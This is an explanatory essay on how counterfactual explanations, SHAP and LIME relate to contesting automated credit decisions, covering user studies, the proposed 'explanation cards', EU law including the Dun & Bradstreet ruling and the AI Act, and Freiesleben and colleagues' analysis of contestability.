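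Showing participants two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate considerably, but did not help them find the faster plan when neither counterfactual matched the timetable. When one matched, participants mostly chose it, and their plans were faster than those based on the ranked list (2.13 semesters compared with 2.34).

The averages for speed include only accepted applications, which makes the ranked list look better. If the acceptance rates in the third experiment were the same for every timetable, about 46 in 100 students with an inconvenient timetable would succeed within two semesters when their counsellors had the ranked list, compared with 4 in 100 when their counsellors had two counterfactuals. But 28 in 100 would fail altogether with the ranked list, compared with 12 in 100 with two counterfactuals. Whether the ranked list is better depends on how much worse it is to fail than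 to wait another semester.

The test also favored the ranked list, because the model was a weighted sum of four skills. In a model whose features interact, changing the top-ranked feature may have no effect unless another feature changes too. The experiments show that counterfactual advice can lead people away from a better option, but not how often this happens to real applicants.

About three quarters of participants preferred the counterfactuals to the ranked list, mainly because the counterfactuals were specific. People's preference for an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it helps them reach their goals.

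### Explanation Cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes that providers tell people what they can infer from an explanation of a particular model, in addition to warning them what not to infer. Its example is a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

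Her plan relies on the bank's model being monotonic, which here means that having more than $14,000, or earning more, would not hurt her. It also relies on the counterfactual being stable, so that it still works if other features, such as her age, change a little. She may also assume that the advice would work for people similar to her, which the paper calls stability around the input.

All of these hold for some models and fail for others, and the applicant can't tell which kind the bank uses. The paper therefore asks the provider to check. If f is the model's score and t the threshold for approval, a counterfactual x′ is stable if there are lower limits l and upper limits u on the features, with l < x′ < u, such that

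f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u.

For example, the applicant with an income of £60,000 and savings of £20,000 needed the two to total £100,000, and her closest counterfactual was an income of £80,000. That counterfactual is unstable, because she would fail if her savings fell by a single pound. An income of £90,000 would be safer advice, because she would still succeed with any income of at least £85,000 and savings of at least £15,000.

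The paper proves that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative in a technical sense, giving no reliable information about how the model behaves. Even a stable counterfactual may have limits too narrow to be useful, so the card has to state those limits.

A sample card for a model trained on German credit data advises an applicant to open a savings account and build up 100 marks. The advice still holds if she saves more, but not if she also opens a checking account. Changes in her housing or in her other loans don't affect it, but a change in her job or her number of dependents might. Without the card, she could easily open both accounts at once and be refused again.

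Another sample card helps a doctor interpret SHAP scores from a model of heart disease. If the scores for age rise from younger to older patients, the doctor may conclude that the predicted risk rises with age. But in one of the paper's examples, the model's prediction for a patient fell as age increased, because the scores of other features changed too. The card therefore shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age is varied for the 50 most similar patients. If these are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the SHAP scores to judge the effect of age.

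The cards address one cause of bad advice, unexpected model behavior near the counterfactual. They don't show whether saving more will affect the applicant's other features, and they stop being reliable if the bank retrains its model. The paper includes no experiment with users. The results of Tešić and Hahn suggest that people respond to plain instructions, but a card contains several conditions, and an applicant has to remember them for as long as it takes to follow the advice.

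### What European law requires

Companies have a legal reason to take explanations seriously. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she did receive made her credit look very good.

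The judges held that the GDPR gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let her express her point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not say it would always be enough. People must also be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how, so a refusal letter that mentioned only some of that data would not meet this requirement.

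These GDPR rights apply today, but only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that people make using the output of systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so someone refused a loan by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR.

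The related duties of the companies that develop these systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses whose high-risk obligations the amendment postponed. Those obligations now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender that buys its software may find it hard to explain a decision, because the developer doesn't have to supply the information needed to interpret the output.

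The revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, is more specific about loans. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express their view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. Member states must apply these rules through their national laws from 20 November 2026.

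### Accepting a decision or contesting it

A right to a review is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what would persuade the reviewer. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that researchers have concentrated on recourse and neglected contestation. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender was right about her and changes her circumstances, ideally so that she both gets the loan and repays it, whereas an applicant who contests a refusal believes she would have repaid the loan without changing anything.

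The paper judges lenders by their own standards. Let p(x) be the true probability that people with features x repay, and suppose the lender wants to approve applicants for whom this exceeds a threshold τ. The correct decision given the features is then to approve if p(x) > τ. The lender doesn't know p or, always, the applicant's true features. It approves if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its model's estimate and x̃ is what its file contains. The paper distinguishes four kinds of error:

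| Term | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The lender misjudged the outcome, for example by refusing someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision differs from the correct one given the person's true features |
| Somewhere contestable | The model makes a wrong decision for some file close to the person's |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimated probability is wrong for some file close to the person's |

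A decision can be epistemically correct and normatively wrong. If 90% of people with an applicant's features repay and the threshold is 80%, the lender is right to approve her on the evidence it has, even if she later defaults. Freiesleben and colleagues think a lender committed to its own standards should reverse a decision when someone shows that the decision falls into either of the first two rows. The last two rows give much weaker grounds for reversal, because nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere.

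### An error near the applicant

People often judge decisions by rules of thumb, for example that nearly identical applicants should get the same answer, or that asking for a larger loan shouldn't help. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight for this applicant. Both results look absurd, and many people would take them as proof that the refusal was wrong.

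The paper proves that counterfactual explanations establish much less than people infer from them, even if the rules of thumb are correct. Its counterexample has a single feature, which equals the true probability of repayment. The correct threshold for approval is 0.5, but the flawed model approves only people with values between 0.25 and 0.75.

| | True probability | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
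|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Someone very similar | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant can correctly complain that the model treats two similar people differently. But the model's mistake was approving the other person, so correcting it would not get her a loan.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. In the same example, the model estimates 0.8 for someone whose true probability is 0.6, and its estimate falls as the true probability rises. LIME would show that the estimate moves in the wrong direction, but the model correctly approves this person and everyone whose true probability is within 0.1 of theirs.

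Anchors, a third method, looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the decision the same for nearly all similar cases. In the German data, a simpler tree refused everyone who met one condition on their current account and wanted a loan for more than about 31 months. A person might object that applicants with good savings should be approved even for long loans. If that rule is right, its overlap with the tree's rule shows that the tree wrongly refuses a similar applicant, but not necessarily the person complaining.

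These examples illustrate the logic but don't test how real lenders behave. The tree that gave a better result for a larger loan classified only 68% of cases correctly. Since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, always predicting "good" would have done better. An absurd result from a more careful model would be more surprising and deserve a closer look.

The argument also addresses only accuracy, as Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside. If changing only an applicant's race in the file reverses a loan refusal, she can object without showing that she would have repaid.

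### Equally good models that disagree

The paper proposes three kinds of evidence about the applicant's own case. One is predictive multiplicity, which is common in models of reoffending and credit. To measure it for one applicant, the lender would rebuild its model repeatedly with other reasonable choices, such as different random numbers, and count how many of the models approve the applicant and how many reject them.

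Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse her. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general, this chance is at least as large as the share of models that give the less common decision.

The theorem concerns a model that the lender has yet to pick, but she already knows that the one it picked refused her. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. To conclude that, she has to assume that each of the 100 models is equally likely to be right. Freiesleben and colleagues defend a similar assumption, arguing that the data and the developers' knowledge support all the models equally.

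Even with that assumption, a vote of 70 to 30 favours the refusal. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weak reason to reverse the decision. The evidence for reversing it would be much stronger if most of the models approved her and the lender happened to use one of the few that did not. Even unanimous models can be wrong if they all learned from the same misleading records.

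### Incorrect data

An applicant has a better case when the lender's file contains a mistake. Suppose the lender with the points system refuses someone for missed payments and high debt, but a clerk has entered her £1,200 debt as £12,000. With the correct figure, the lender's own program would approve her.

This argument assumes that the model makes the correct decision when it has the correct data. A lender that keeps using the model can hardly deny this. But not every mistake changes the decision. If the applicant also had a short credit history, correcting the record of her debt alone would not reverse the refusal.

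To build such a case, she has to see her data and find out what the model would have decided with other values. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting people run the model on a limited number of inputs of their choice. This is effectively a counterfactual test, so the paper objects less to counterfactuals than to having the lender choose them. The closest counterfactual might have concerned her missed payments, which the lender had recorded correctly. If she chooses the inputs, she can test the figure that looks wrong to her.

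### Evidence the model did not consider

A refusal can follow correctly from accurate data and still be a mistake, because the data omit a relevant fact. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%. It refuses a woman who has missed payments, because only 70% of applicants with similar records repay. Half of these applicants missed payments because of a technical fault at their bank, and 90% of that half repay, compared with 50% of the other half. If she provides a letter from her bank confirming the fault, her estimated chance of repaying rises to 90%, and the lender should approve her.

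Freiesleben and colleagues call this "overruling evidence" and appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that lenders who know the probabilities perfectly make no more wrong decisions on average when they use additional features. As stated, the result is guaranteed only if the threshold is one half.

A lender that approves only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying can make more mistakes after it gets new evidence. Suppose 85% of 200 similar applicants would repay. The lender approves them all and is wrong about the 30 who default. New evidence then divides them into 100 people with a 95% chance of repaying and 100 with a 75% chance. The lender approves the first group, of whom 5 default, and refuses the second, of whom 75 would have repaid, so it is now wrong about 80.

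The principle still holds if one weights mistakes by their severity instead of just counting them. A threshold of 80% makes sense for a lender that considers a default four times as bad as refusing a good borrower. With that weighting, the weighted total of mistakes falls from 120 to 95. More evidence is still worth having, but it serves the lender's priorities, which a refused applicant may not share.

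Overruling evidence is also the hardest of the three kinds to assess. The lender has no model that includes the letter from the bank, so someone has to judge how much the letter changes the applicant's chance of repaying. In the example, we know that 90% of such people repay, but usually nobody will know the rate.

### Trade secrets and the burden on the person

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some claim to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view would cover new evidence, and under the regulation's preamble companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. The argument is weakest for multiplicity, because the Court of Justice of the European Union referred to the procedure and principles "actually applied", which suggests the model the company used rather than others it might have trained.

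Lenders may reasonably object that letting people run the model would expose their software, since eight queries would be enough to learn every decision of the points system. That objection doesn't justify hiding the result of a vote among 100 models, which reveals hardly anything about how any of them works. Where a real secret is involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires the company to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Similarly, an official could run the corrected file through the model and report only the decision.

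Cost is a more serious objection. The lender would have to train additional models that meet its standards for fairness as well as accuracy, answer queries and read applicants' submissions. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision would otherwise have little practical value, and that a company that can't support it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. This argument is convincing for a mortgage but less so for a €10 phone contract, where a quick review by a person might be cheaper for everyone.

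The applicant also has work to do. She has to notice the wrong figure, prove the right one, or explain why a letter from her bank should matter, and people with little time or money will find this hardest. The lender could take over part of this work by showing applicants their data before it decides, and by automatically referring cases to staff when its models disagree. The applicant would still have to supply any evidence that only she has.
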